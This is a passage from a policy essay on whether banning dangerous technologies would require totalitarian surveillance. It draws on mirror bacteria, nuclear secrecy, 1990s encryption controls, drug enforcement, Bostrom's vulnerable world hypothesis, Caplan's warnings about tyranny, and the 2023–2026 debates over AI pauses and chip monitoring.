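The closest thing to the relinquishment Joy proposed is the current effort to prevent the creation of mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and living things overwhelmingly use only one of them. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise such bacteria, which could then spread through people, animals and crops. They recommended that research aimed at creating them "not be permitted" (quoted in Issues in Science and Technology's *Reconsidering “Mirror Life”*, 2025) and that funders refuse to pay for it.

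Some of the 38 had once tried to build mirror life. According to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million as recently as 2019 to a group that wanted to make mirror cells, and Chinese and European funders supported similar work. The scientists behind the warning now believe nobody is pursuing such work.

Giving up mirror life requires little sacrifice. Mirror molecules may make longer-lasting drugs, but chemists can produce the molecules without a living cell. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) found few foreseeable benefits in the organisms beyond satisfying curiosity and ambition. Creating one would also take more than ten years, according to estimates reported by Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (2025), though a concerted effort costing $500 million to $1 billion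 might shorten that. Few people could spend that much without a funder noticing what the money was for.

The restraint was still mostly informal in 2026. Several American funders had refused to support work aimed at mirror life, but Britain's main public funder had only added mirror biology to a list of research that could be misused. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. By February no major scientific body had adopted one, which disappointed Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. He said a promise not to do research that leads directly to mirror life ought to be uncontroversial.

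Deciding what else to forbid is harder, and this is the problem of "granularity" that Kurzweil had raised. A mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the cell's machinery for making proteins, would help drug makers but would also be a big step towards a mirror cell. Some scientists want to draw the line there. Fady would prefer that nobody made one, but said he could accept it if researchers never put it into a cell. Gérard Escher, an adviser to the Geneva science foundation GESDA, argued for a few clear, narrow red lines instead of sweeping global frameworks, at a meeting reported in the foundation's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). Narrow lines are easier to police because fewer people have a reason to cross them.

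Funders can prevent mirror-life research only while it is expensive and most of them agree not to fund it. Cuéllar and his coauthors warned that if too few make that commitment, researchers will find another funder. According to *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026), the UN's scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that further progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, and so widen "the range of actors who might attempt" it.

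*Risky Business*, from NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, suggests closer control. Sellers of special reagents, synthetic enzymes and enzyme-design software would check their customers, and AI would monitor early-stage research for worrying trends. This goes well beyond Asilomar, because scientists' work would be read before they had asked for anything. But it is still targeted monitoring of a small field, and would become much more intrusive only if an amateur could do the work with ordinary supplies.

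### The secret of the hydrogen bomb

Joy wanted to limit the pursuit of knowledge as well as its use, and the United States has tried to do this with nuclear weapons since 1946. The Atomic Energy Act restricts all information about weapon design unless the government has released it. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because the restriction applies from the moment someone works it out, even if that person has never seen a government document.

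The doctrine had its main test in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine in Wisconsin, prepared to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the design together from public sources, interviews and tours of weapons factories. The government sued, and a federal judge stopped publication. He reasoned that wrongly ruling for the magazine could lead to nuclear annihilation, after which nobody would have any rights left to protect.

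The ban lasted about six months. During the case, a researcher for the magazine's side found reports on weapon design on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, and the government closed that section. Then Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer interested in nuclear weapons, described similar ideas in a letter to a senator. A Madison newspaper printed the letter in September, the government dropped its case, and the article appeared in November. No higher court decided whether the doctrine was constitutional.

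An earlier experiment suggests that the secret had never offered much protection. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb using only public information. In less than three years they produced a design that the laboratory judged credible, though they did not have the plutonium to build it. Controls on nuclear material kept working after the knowledge had spread, but Joy was worried about technologies for which knowledge would be enough.

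None of this involved much surveillance. The government went after one article and one library, and left physicists' private thoughts and writing alone. Enforcing the doctrine strictly would have required reading their notes and letters, which the government never seriously attempted.

### Encryption and the Clipper chip

For most of the 1990s American law treated strong encryption software as a munition, which nobody could export without a licence. The aim was to let the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and breaks codes, keep reading foreign messages. Companies could usually export software with keys of only 40 bits, which have about 1.1 trillion possibilities. Americans could use 128-bit keys at home, and because each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, these have about 300 million billion billion times as many. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French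 computer scientist, found a 40-bit key in eight days using spare time on about 120 computers.

US export controls did not stop strong encryption from spreading abroad. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years but never charged him. MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, because the export rules did not cover printed books, and people abroad scanned it back into a computer. Another programmer, Daniel Bernstein, persuaded a federal court that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment.

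In 1993 the White House had proposed a different approach, the Clipper chip, which the NSA designed. The chip would encrypt telephone calls strongly, but two government agencies would each hold half of its key, and police with legal authority could combine the halves to listen. The plan was nominally voluntary, so the people the police most wanted to hear could buy other encryption. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories also showed that a user could forge the data that police needed to decrypt calls. Only a 16-bit checksum protected that data, so a forger needed about 65,000 guesses, which took about 42 minutes. Hardly anyone outside the government bought the chip.

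The Clinton administration dropped most of the export controls on encryption software in January 2000, three months before Joy's essay came out. The controls had failed because anyone could copy the software for free, foreigners could write their own, and banks and online shops needed it. Such software is about as hard to detect as a forbidden thing can be, yet the government gave up on the controls instead of starting the searches of everyone's computers that critics of relinquishment might have expected.

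The government had given up in public, but documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 revealed that the NSA had been spending about $250 million a year on a programme that included covertly weakening commercial encryption products. After losing the argument over Clipper, officials had found a way to get much of what they wanted without asking voters. The critics have a strong point here, because a government that drops an open control may still pursue the same aim in secret.

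### The cryptography findings of 2026

Control of knowledge became an issue in cryptography again in December 2026. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced jointly that, while testing unreleased AI models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards meant to withstand quantum computers.

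Two days earlier, the New York Times had reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted them to confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported that the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause, but said it was unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

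The companies did not announce a pause in their statement. They had restricted access to the findings, and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. In July, by contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had openly described two attacks, one on a proposed signature scheme and one on a reduced version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use.

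Keeping the methods secret may give people more time, which is very useful here because a replacement already exists. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the newer standards by the middle of 2027. Secrecy is unlikely to last much longer than that, because the weaknesses are in the mathematics and other researchers can look for them. Those researchers can also infer from the announcement that there is something to find. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that the silence meant somebody was working on a bomb.

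The government did not have to watch the public to do any of this, since it was dealing with a few companies that had reported their own discoveries. VandeHei's account should still worry anyone who shares Trei's fear of unaccountable power. He thought the administration handled the encryption problem smartly, but he also wrote that it had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, which he likened to "a secret regulatory regime". The NSA is also an odd referee, because it breaks codes as well as protecting them. Secret control of a few companies is far from totalitarianism, but the public cannot easily tell whether officials are using it well.

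### Drugs and the telephone

Drug prohibition is the strongest example for the objectors. Hundreds of millions of people want drugs, small groups can make or grow them almost anywhere, and buyers and sellers both want the deal, so there is rarely a victim to call the police. Officers therefore have to find the offences themselves, through informers, undercover purchases, searches and wiretaps.

For years, American police tapped telephones for drug cases far more often than for all other crimes combined. The federal courts' annual Wiretap Report for 2014 listed 3,554 wiretaps that judges had authorised in criminal investigations, and drugs were the most serious offence under investigation in 89% of them. By 2018 the share had fallen to 46% of 2,937, although a growing category of "other" offences also included some related to drugs. This is targeted surveillance, since each wiretap needs a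 judge's order and there are only a few thousand a year in a country of more than 300 million people.

The Drug Enforcement Administration went further. From 1992 to 2013 it secretly collected records of nearly every call from the United States to as many as 116 countries that it linked to drug trafficking. *USA Today* revealed the program in 2015. The records contained numbers and times but no conversations, and the agency got them without a judge's approval. This was mass surveillance, and a democratic government began it to enforce a drug ban nearly a decade before the attacks of September 2001.

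Policing did not make the ban on drugs work. The United Nations estimated that 316 million people used an illegal drug in 2023 and that cocaine production had reached a record high. Postrel's remark in Reason about cocaine facilities still holds.

Prohibition in the 1920s was similar on a smaller scale. Congress generally barred officers from getting a warrant to search an ordinary house unless someone was selling liquor there, and home brewing flourished. Federal agents instead tapped the phone lines of Roy Olmstead, a Seattle bootlegger, for months without a warrant. The Supreme Court allowed this in 1928 by five votes to four, and did not reverse itself until 1967, more than thirty years after Prohibition ended in 1933.

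Drugs are an imperfect guide to Joy's problem, and the differences favour both sides. Very few people want to make a plague, so there would be far fewer offenders. But they would have no customers to call, so wiretaps would catch a smaller share of them. Governments also tolerate a lot of drug dealing. If one sale could end civilisation, the police would ask for much more than they have now, and many voters would probably agree.

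### Signing for cold medicine

Methamphetamine is a good test of whether a government can stop home production without entering people's homes. Small producers made it from pseudoephedrine, an ingredient in cold medicine. A federal law passed in 2006, after many states had acted, requires American shops to keep the medicine behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. Nearly every buyer must show identification and sign a log, and may buy no more than 3.6 grams of pseudoephedrine a day. Shops must keep the log for at least two years.

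This chokepoint affects everyone who buys medicine for a blocked nose. It resembles a cash-deposit reporting law with a threshold close to zero, although the log covers only one kind of purchase. Innocent people have still got into trouble. In 2009 police in Indiana arrested Sally Harpold, a grandmother who had exceeded the limit in a similar state law by buying two boxes of cold medicine for her family within a week.

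The restrictions reduced home production. The economists Carlos Dobkin, Nancy Nicosia and Matthew Weinberg compared states that had introduced restrictions at different times, and estimated in 2014 that the rules had cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36%. The economists found little sign that people used less of the drug. Some producers paid groups of people to buy the legal amount in one shop after another, and others switched to a method that needed only a plastic bottle and a few packets of pills. Large Mexican producers supplied much of the rest of the market, and later stopped needing pseudoephedrine at all.

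Dobkin and Nicosia had earlier studied what happened when the authorities shut down two big suppliers of ingredients in 1995. The price of methamphetamine rose from about $30 to $100 a gram, and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions for the drug fell by half. Within four months the price was back to normal, and most of the other effects had gone within eighteen months. Closing the two companies had a bigger effect than recording the names of millions of pharmacy shoppers did later, but it lasted only until other suppliers replaced them.

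Monitoring shop sales of an ingredient eliminated a third of home methamphetamine laboratories, which counts against the claim that governments can affect home production only by watching homes. But a ban on a self-spreading weapon might need to eliminate 99%. Restricting an ingredient works only until producers find a substitute, and the profits from methamphetamine gave them a strong reason to look for one.

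### When policing becomes heavy

| Case | Demand | Footprint | Scarce input | Gatekeeper | Policing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA in the 1970s | Strong among scientists | One laboratory | Expertise | Funders and universities | Review committees |
| Cloned or edited babies | Weak to moderate | A clinic | Skilled embryologists | Medical regulators | Licences and a few prosecutions |
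| Mirror bacteria | Very weak | Large for now | Money and expertise | Funders | Mostly informal refusals |
| Design of nuclear weapons | Moderate | A desk | None for the idea, but bomb material for its use | Weak outside government | Secrecy and one major lawsuit |
| Encryption in the 1990s | Strong | Any computer | None | None | Export licences, then retreat in public |
| Illegal drugs | Very strong | A kitchen or a field | Sometimes an ingredient | None | Wiretaps, searches, purchase logs and bulk telephone records |

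Limits on work that needed little space did not by themselves lead to heavy policing. Biologists could do recombinant DNA work in a single room, but their desire for grants and careers was enough to make them comply. Policing became heavy when many people badly wanted what was forbidden, could make it with common materials and didn't need a professional body's approval.

Encryption had all of these features, yet the government openly backed down from restricting it, so the features do not make heavy policing inevitable. The difference between encryption and drugs probably has a lot to do with who wanted them. Banks and software companies could explain to Congress why they needed strong encryption, while drug users had no such lobby. Officials also never believed that a leaked encryption program would kill millions of people.

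Joy's proposal could fall at either end of this table, depending on how much it forbids. Hardly anyone wants an engineered plague, and most people trained to make one are employed by institutions that depend on funders and licences. But a ban on the knowledge behind it would also forbid work that doctors, companies and patients badly want. The government would then have far more people to watch, most of them with good reasons for their work.

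## Accepting universal surveillance to prevent catastrophe

Some writers have asked what a government should do if a single violation of a ban, unlike a drug sale or a leaked encryption program, could end civilisation. They accept much of what Joy's critics said about the surveillance needed to prevent every violation, and conclude that people may have to accept that surveillance.

### The urn of inventions

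The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known version of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks only luck has kept humanity from drawing one.

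Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history of the atomic bomb. In it, Leo Szilard, the physicist who first thought of a nuclear chain reaction, discovers in 1933 that anyone can set one off with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He cannot persuade his colleagues to keep quiet without explaining why, and explaining would spread the secret. If the American government closes the physics departments, some of the expelled students will guess the reason. Once cities begin to explode, governments confiscate glass and batteries, pay informers, raid homes and execute offenders on the spot. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario, because in the pessimistic one law and order breaks down completely.

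Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people have very varied motives. A few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation here means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

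A world can be vulnerable in four ways, and surveillance of individuals is central to only one of them.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | Use of watching individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Easy nuclear weapons | Central |
| 2a | Powerful states gain by using destructive weapons | A nuclear first strike that the attacker would survive | Doubtful, and it might make war more likely |
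| 2b | Many people each do a little damage, which adds up | Much worse global warming | Often small, since governments can punish polluters later |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Almost none, since nobody intends harm |

Even with the first type, the danger depends on how hard the weapon is to make and how much damage it does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, Bostrom thinks most cities might survive. If the same team could make a germ that killed billions after a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

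Bostrom finds relinquishment in its general form "exceedingly unpromising", because stopping all dangerous technology would mean stopping nearly all invention. He does favour speeding up protective technologies and giving up particular lines of work, such as enriching uranium with lasers. But these measures help mainly against foreseen dangers, while surveillance might also stop an attack that used an unexpected method.

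Huemer (2020), a libertarian philosopher, reluctantly reaches a similar position in *The Case for Tyranny*. He had not previously thought there were any very strong arguments against libertarianism. He argues that technology keeps getting more powerful and cheaper to use, and that people can nearly always use it to cause harm, so one person will eventually be able to destroy everything. Restrictions and defences may both fail because nobody can anticipate every threat, and he thinks attacking is generally cheaper than defending. The only option he sees left is constant monitoring of everyone, including government officials, and he asks readers to suggest something better.

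Huemer extends a trend very far. Nuclear weapons are an obvious exception so far, because their materials are still hard to produce eighty years after the first bomb. He also admits that he chose his title to attract clicks. He would probably reject the claim that universal monitoring is totalitarian in itself, since he was not arguing for concentration camps or a ban on criticising the government.

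### The freedom tag

Bostrom calls his example of intensive surveillance the "High-tech Panopticon", after a prison design in which a guard can see into every cell. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag would continuously upload encrypted sound and video, and AI would classify the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects. If something looked suspicious, the software would alert a "freedom officer", who could question the wearer through the tag or send an inspector, the police or a drone. People could take the tag off only in places with adequate sensors of their own, which would include most buildings and cars. Bostrom gave the tag an Orwellian name to remind readers of all the ways a government could use it.

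He calculates that if the price fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world GDP, though he doesn't predict what the system would cost. At that price, the total for eight billion people would be about $1.1 trillion a year, and he thinks savings on ordinary policing might more than cover it.

The number of officers needed would depend heavily on how often the software raised false alarms. Suppose an officer spends five minutes on each alarm and works eight hours a day. If the software wrongly flagged each person once a year, about 230,000 officers on duty each day could handle the alarms. If it flagged each person once a day, the system would need 83 million, and paying them about $13,000 each would use up the whole budget. AI that could do the officers' job would be much cheaper, but using it would remove the people who might refuse an improper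 order.

The system would partly protect privacy by blurring intimate parts of the body, and it could hide faces and names until investigators needed them. Both software and people would watch the officers. In a note, Bostrom suggests sending an anonymous recording to 100 random citizens, and passing it to the authorities only if at least ten thought it needed investigation. He also describes "structured transparency", in which several independent bodies must give permission before the system can operate, and officials see only what they need. He thinks this might make the system "somewhat resistant" to misuse, but leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it.

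Bostrom's argument about timing makes these safeguards more important. A laboratory might publish a discovery one week and a blogger might explain how to misuse it the next, which would leave no time to build a surveillance system. Governments would therefore need to build it in advance, although they could leave most of it switched off. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that building it is risky even if nobody intends to switch it fully on.

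### How far Bostrom endorses it

Bostrom's wording in these passages is conditional, though they are easy to quote as a recommendation. He writes that civilisation would need real-time worldwide surveillance if it wanted a general ability to survive inventions that let individuals kill hundreds of millions of people. He says the strength of this reason for surveillance is roughly proportional to the probability that his hypothesis is true. The paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments for and against. A reader made much the same point in a comment on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that had described Bostrom's plan as a "one-size-fits-all antidote".

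The paper does conclude, though, that there is a "pro tanto reason" to strengthen surveillance, meaning a genuine reason that others may outweigh. It says almost nothing about the drawbacks because they are well known. Bostrom also considers a world in which one malicious person could cause a pandemic that killed billions. He compares a state there that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protected their privacy, to a failed state that harbours terrorists. For now, he suggests starting with much narrower measures, such as background checks in some laboratories.

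Bostrom therefore agrees with Joy's critics that if people can do the dangerous work anywhere, only surveillance of nearly everyone could stop it. Postrel rejected the ban for this reason, whereas Bostrom thinks it is a reason to consider the surveillance. More evidence for the claim they share will not settle this disagreement, which is about the objection's last premise, that totalitarian rule is worse than the danger or that something else would work as well.

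Bostrom's version also creates a problem for the critics. The surveillance he describes would stop people from misusing technology, so that everyone else could safely go on inventing. If one person with the technology could kill everybody, rejecting the ban would not remove the need for surveillance, and might increase it, because more people would have the technology.

### Caplan on a tyranny without an outside

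Caplan's chapter on totalitarianism, published eleven years earlier in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), contains a serious reply. Bostrom defines existential catastrophe to include severe, permanent damage to humanity's potential as well as extinction, so a world tyranny that never ended would qualify. Caplan thought an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

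He argued that such regimes could have lasted much longer than they did. Stalin and Mao were secure even while millions of their people starved, and both ruled until they died. But their regimes had difficulty finding equally committed successors. Party leaders could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and many lost faith in their own system. A totalitarian state could shut out the rest of the world, but it would then stagnate and fall behind its rivals. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals, and nobody in it could look abroad for evidence of a better life.

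Caplan's 5% estimate for a lasting world tyranny depends heavily on how many countries there are. He put the chance at 25% if the number falls to one, but only 0.1% if it does not fall. If these were the only two possibilities, his overall estimate would imply about a one in five chance of world government in the next thousand years. He expected any such government to begin democratically, but feared it might become a tyranny.

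This argument counts more against the global governance Bostrom wants than against the surveillance he proposes. Caplan thought better surveillance was unlikely to make totalitarianism last longer. He argued that the Soviet government after Stalin kept people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The real threat to the regime came from secret sceptics inside the party, and cameras would do little to expose them. He worried more about brain scans, genetic screening and medicine that could keep a dictator alive.

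He may have underrated surveillance. If a party official told his wife he had doubts, a freedom tag would record the conversation, and AI could find it among billions of others. The party could then rule the official out as a future leader, which would help solve the problem of succession.

Caplan conceded that a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were doomed without decisive action. But he thought that people had often exaggerated such dangers, and that tyranny creates new ones because subordinates are afraid to report bad news. Stalin, for instance, ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. A frightened official in a surveillance state might similarly hide an accident at a government laboratory.

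### Reducing the number of attackers

Surveillance might also create more of the people it is meant to stop. Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, suggests that totalitarianism radicalises a significant part of the apocalyptic residual. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade Earth. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which more surveillance slowly produces totalitarian conditions, which radicalise more people and so increase the danger.

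This could happen, but he relies on the novel rather than data about real attackers. Even in the novel, the astrophysicist's main collaborator is an American billionaire who has become a radical environmentalist. Aum Shinrikyo and the Unabomber came from democracies.

The effect would also have to be very large to cancel out a system that worked well. If surveillance stopped 99 out of 100 attackers, the number of would-be attackers would have to grow a hundredfold before as many got through as without it. If it stopped half of them, the number would only have to double.

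Ćirković recommends research on deradicalisation, and a map of possible technologies so that researchers can recognise black balls and leave them in the urn. In *Insanely Destructive Devices* (2004), his answer to Joy, the law professor Lawrence Lessig had already made a similar case for reducing the number of attackers. He described a course he had taught on the problem with the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson. He called some students' first reaction "positively Soviet": they wanted the government to control science, review publications and perhaps monitor communications. The class soon saw that this would be futile, since someone could hide the work in the wilds of Montana, and that it would destroy much of what makes a society free.

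Then a student suggested giving people fewer reasons to attack. Lessig concluded that if a government cannot control the supply of such devices, it should reduce the demand for them, and he thought American foreign policy was doing the opposite. He accepted that no one can reason with "crazies", but thought a society could reduce the incentives to become one. *Contemplating Insane Destructiveness* (2006), a blog post about his column, went much further, describing ending global poverty, promoting universal health care and education, and building accountable institutions as the only way to manage the new weapons.

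Bostrom is doubtful about this approach. He thinks halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a new technology would require. Suppose each attacker could kill somewhere between a million people and everyone on Earth. Killing 15% of eight billion people would then take between one and 1,200 attackers. That range spans about ten doublings, and under Bostrom's assumption the number required is about equally likely to fall within any of them. Halving the number of attackers prevents disaster only if the number required lies between the original number and half of it, which has about a one in ten chance of happening.

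That calculation leaves out the value of delay. In Sotos's model, halving the number of people who might destroy civilisation doubles civilisation's median survival time. Reducing the number of attackers also gives nobody power over everyone else. This approach is more promising against groups such as Aum, which need recruits, than against a lone attacker whose motives have little to do with how others have treated him.

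### International regulation backed by force

Hughes took a position between Joy and the libertarians. He called relinquishment "quixotic", partly because a comprehensive ban would stop countries that obeyed it from developing defences against those that did not. He thought self-regulation was a welcome but insufficient first step. He wanted international agencies that could monitor and inspect, and enforce their rules with anything from economic sanctions to military force.

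Under his scheme, DNA-synthesis machines would carry electronic locators and block the production of dangerous pathogens, and only approved laboratories could buy them. Intelligence analysts would search scientific publications for signs of threatening research, and authorities would review some research before publication. This is mostly targeted monitoring, although reviewing research before publication would restrict free speech.

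Hughes's scheme may not catch a lone attacker because, as he admitted, people can deceive monitoring systems, and laboratories had become so small that even a right to inspect "anytime, anywhere" was of little use. For AI, he thought surveillance would have to extend throughout the world's information infrastructure. Tracking special machines might be enough if the dangerous work requires them, but if it requires only an ordinary computer, his proposal becomes much more like Bostrom's.

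He also gave a good reason to keep society open. The main threats, he argued, come from secret military programmes and from groups hidden in closed regimes, whereas in a democracy trade unions and campaigners can investigate and raise the alarm. The Soviet biological weapons programme supports his argument, because it stayed secret for years in a country whose police watched people closely. But his agencies would need power over governments that refused to cooperate, and he quoted Albert Einstein's 1947 call for a "supranational authority". Caplan feared that such an authority might become a world government.

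### Comparing the risks

The choice can be set out with four numbers. Let C be the chance of catastrophe without universal surveillance, and S the chance that surveillance would prevent it. Let T be the amount by which surveillance raises the chance of permanent tyranny, and W the number of times worse the tyranny would be than the catastrophe. Leaving aside everyday costs and benefits, such as lost privacy and less crime, the surveillance is worth accepting if

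C × S > T × W

The table gives the largest value of T, in percentage points, that someone should accept.

| Chance of catastrophe (C) | Chance surveillance prevents it (S) | Largest T if both are equally bad | Largest T if tyranny is five times worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 50% | 5 | 1 |
| 10% | 90% | 9 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 10% | 5 | 1 |
| 50% | 90% | 45 | 9 |

By Caplan's estimates, uniting the world under one government would raise the chance of lasting tyranny from 5% to 25%. If that were the only way to make surveillance 90% effective at preventing catastrophe, and tyranny and catastrophe were equally bad, the chance of catastrophe would have to be above 22% to justify world government. If tyranny were five times as bad, even certain catastrophe would not justify it.

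Surveillance by separate national governments is much easier to justify on Caplan's view, because freer countries could still exist. If it added only half a percentage point to the risk of tyranny and was 90% effective at preventing catastrophe, a 0.6% chance of catastrophe would be enough to justify it. But attackers could move to a country that did not watch them. If this reduced the effectiveness to 10%, the chance of catastrophe would have to be at least 5%. Bostrom wants global governance partly to close such gaps, but on Caplan's view it would also make surveillance more dangerous.

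The value of W depends on which catastrophe people are trying to prevent. A plague that killed 15% of humanity would meet Bostrom's definition of devastation, but the survivors could rebuild, whereas people under a permanent tyranny could not. Huemer estimated that humanity might have 100 trillion lives ahead of it, which would make a one in a million chance of extinction equivalent to 100 million deaths. By the same reasoning, a small chance of permanent tyranny is very bad, since many of those lives would be spent under it.

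The risk of tyranny also grows the longer the system exists. If there were a 0.1% chance each year that someone would seize it and rule permanently, the total risk would be about 2% after twenty years and 10% after a century. At 1% a year, it would be 63% after a century. A system that governments dismantled once a vaccine was ready would be far safer than a permanent one. But Bostrom thinks some technologies may never have an adequate defence, and he quotes a warning that such a system would be hard to dismantle.

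Refusing to build the system would still leave some risk of tyranny because, as Joy had argued, attacks would themselves lead to surveillance. If there were a 10% chance of a terrible attack, and a 20% chance that the response to it would become a permanent tyranny, the risk of tyranny by this route would be 2%, and a system that prevented the attack would remove it. Bostrom expects that after the destruction of a few great cities, many people would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He suggests that a careful project begun in calm times might reduce the risk of totalitarianism by taking the place of a worse one begun in a crisis.

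## The same charge against AI pauses and treaties since 2023

Bostrom wrote about inventions that nobody had yet made, but in March 2023 campaigners began calling for limits on AI, which companies were already selling. Critics soon revived the charge made against Joy, that such limits would require totalitarian surveillance, and added some new ones.

### What the campaigners asked for

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It asked that the pause be "public and verifiable", and that governments impose it if the laboratories did not quickly agree. It also called for lasting measures, including new regulators and the tracking of "large pools of computational capability". It cited as precedents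 human cloning and changes to the human germline, where professional gatekeepers had done most of the policing.

The Future of Life Institute said in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to ban all AI research or withdraw existing products. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk, but the companies did not pause. Six months later, Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that executives were in a "race to the bottom".

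Eliezer Yudkowsky, cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought a six-month pause would achieve nothing. A week after the letter, he published *Pausing AI developments isn't enough* (2023) in *TIME*, calling for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Under his plan, governments would shut down the big clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train AI, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system, and lower the cap as training methods became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and accept some risk of nuclear war.

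Yudkowsky had belonged to the same small community as Joy's critics. *The AI Doomers*, a podcast episode in which Max More appears, traces the movement to halt AI development to the Extropians.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would kill everyone if companies built it with anything like present methods. They wanted a treaty that moved all the computing power able to train such systems into places where several countries could monitor it. Since nobody knows how much is safe, they suggested a low threshold. Keeping more than the equivalent of eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 without monitoring, even in a garage, would be a crime. They would also outlaw publishing research on more efficient AI methods. MIRI later drafted a treaty along these lines.

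A shorter statement, which the Future of Life Institute dates to September 2025, attracted many more signatures, over 134,000. Its signatories want to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. They did not specify how to enforce the prohibition.

### Watching everyone's computer

Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning researcher and cofounder of the teaching group fast.ai, made the fullest version of the surveillance charge in 2023. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) attacked plans to license AI developers, especially the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, many of whose authors had ties to OpenAI or Google. He argued that licensing could not work while ordinary people kept their computers. The GPUs that train AI also run computer games, and gamers owned more computing power than AI developers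 did. Volunteers could link their machines over the internet, as they had already done to search for signals from extraterrestrials. One entrepreneur was even designing a training machine that would draw no more power than an electric car charger, so that it would not look suspicious in a house.

Howard concluded that only bombing data centres and "global surveillance of all computers" could make licensing effective. Postrel had made the same argument about microbes in garages. In support, Howard cited Yonadav Shavit, who had designed a scheme for monitoring AI chips. Shavit had written that enforcing such rules exhaustively would mean policing people's personal computers, which was "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". But Shavit took this as a reason to monitor only the specialised chips in data centres.

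So far the evidence supports Shavit. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander reported that the largest successful training run on scattered machines had reached about 0.1% of the scale of the leading models, and even that run had used specialised AI chips. He also gave an estimate that training one leading model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, a project large enough to be noticed without searching houses.

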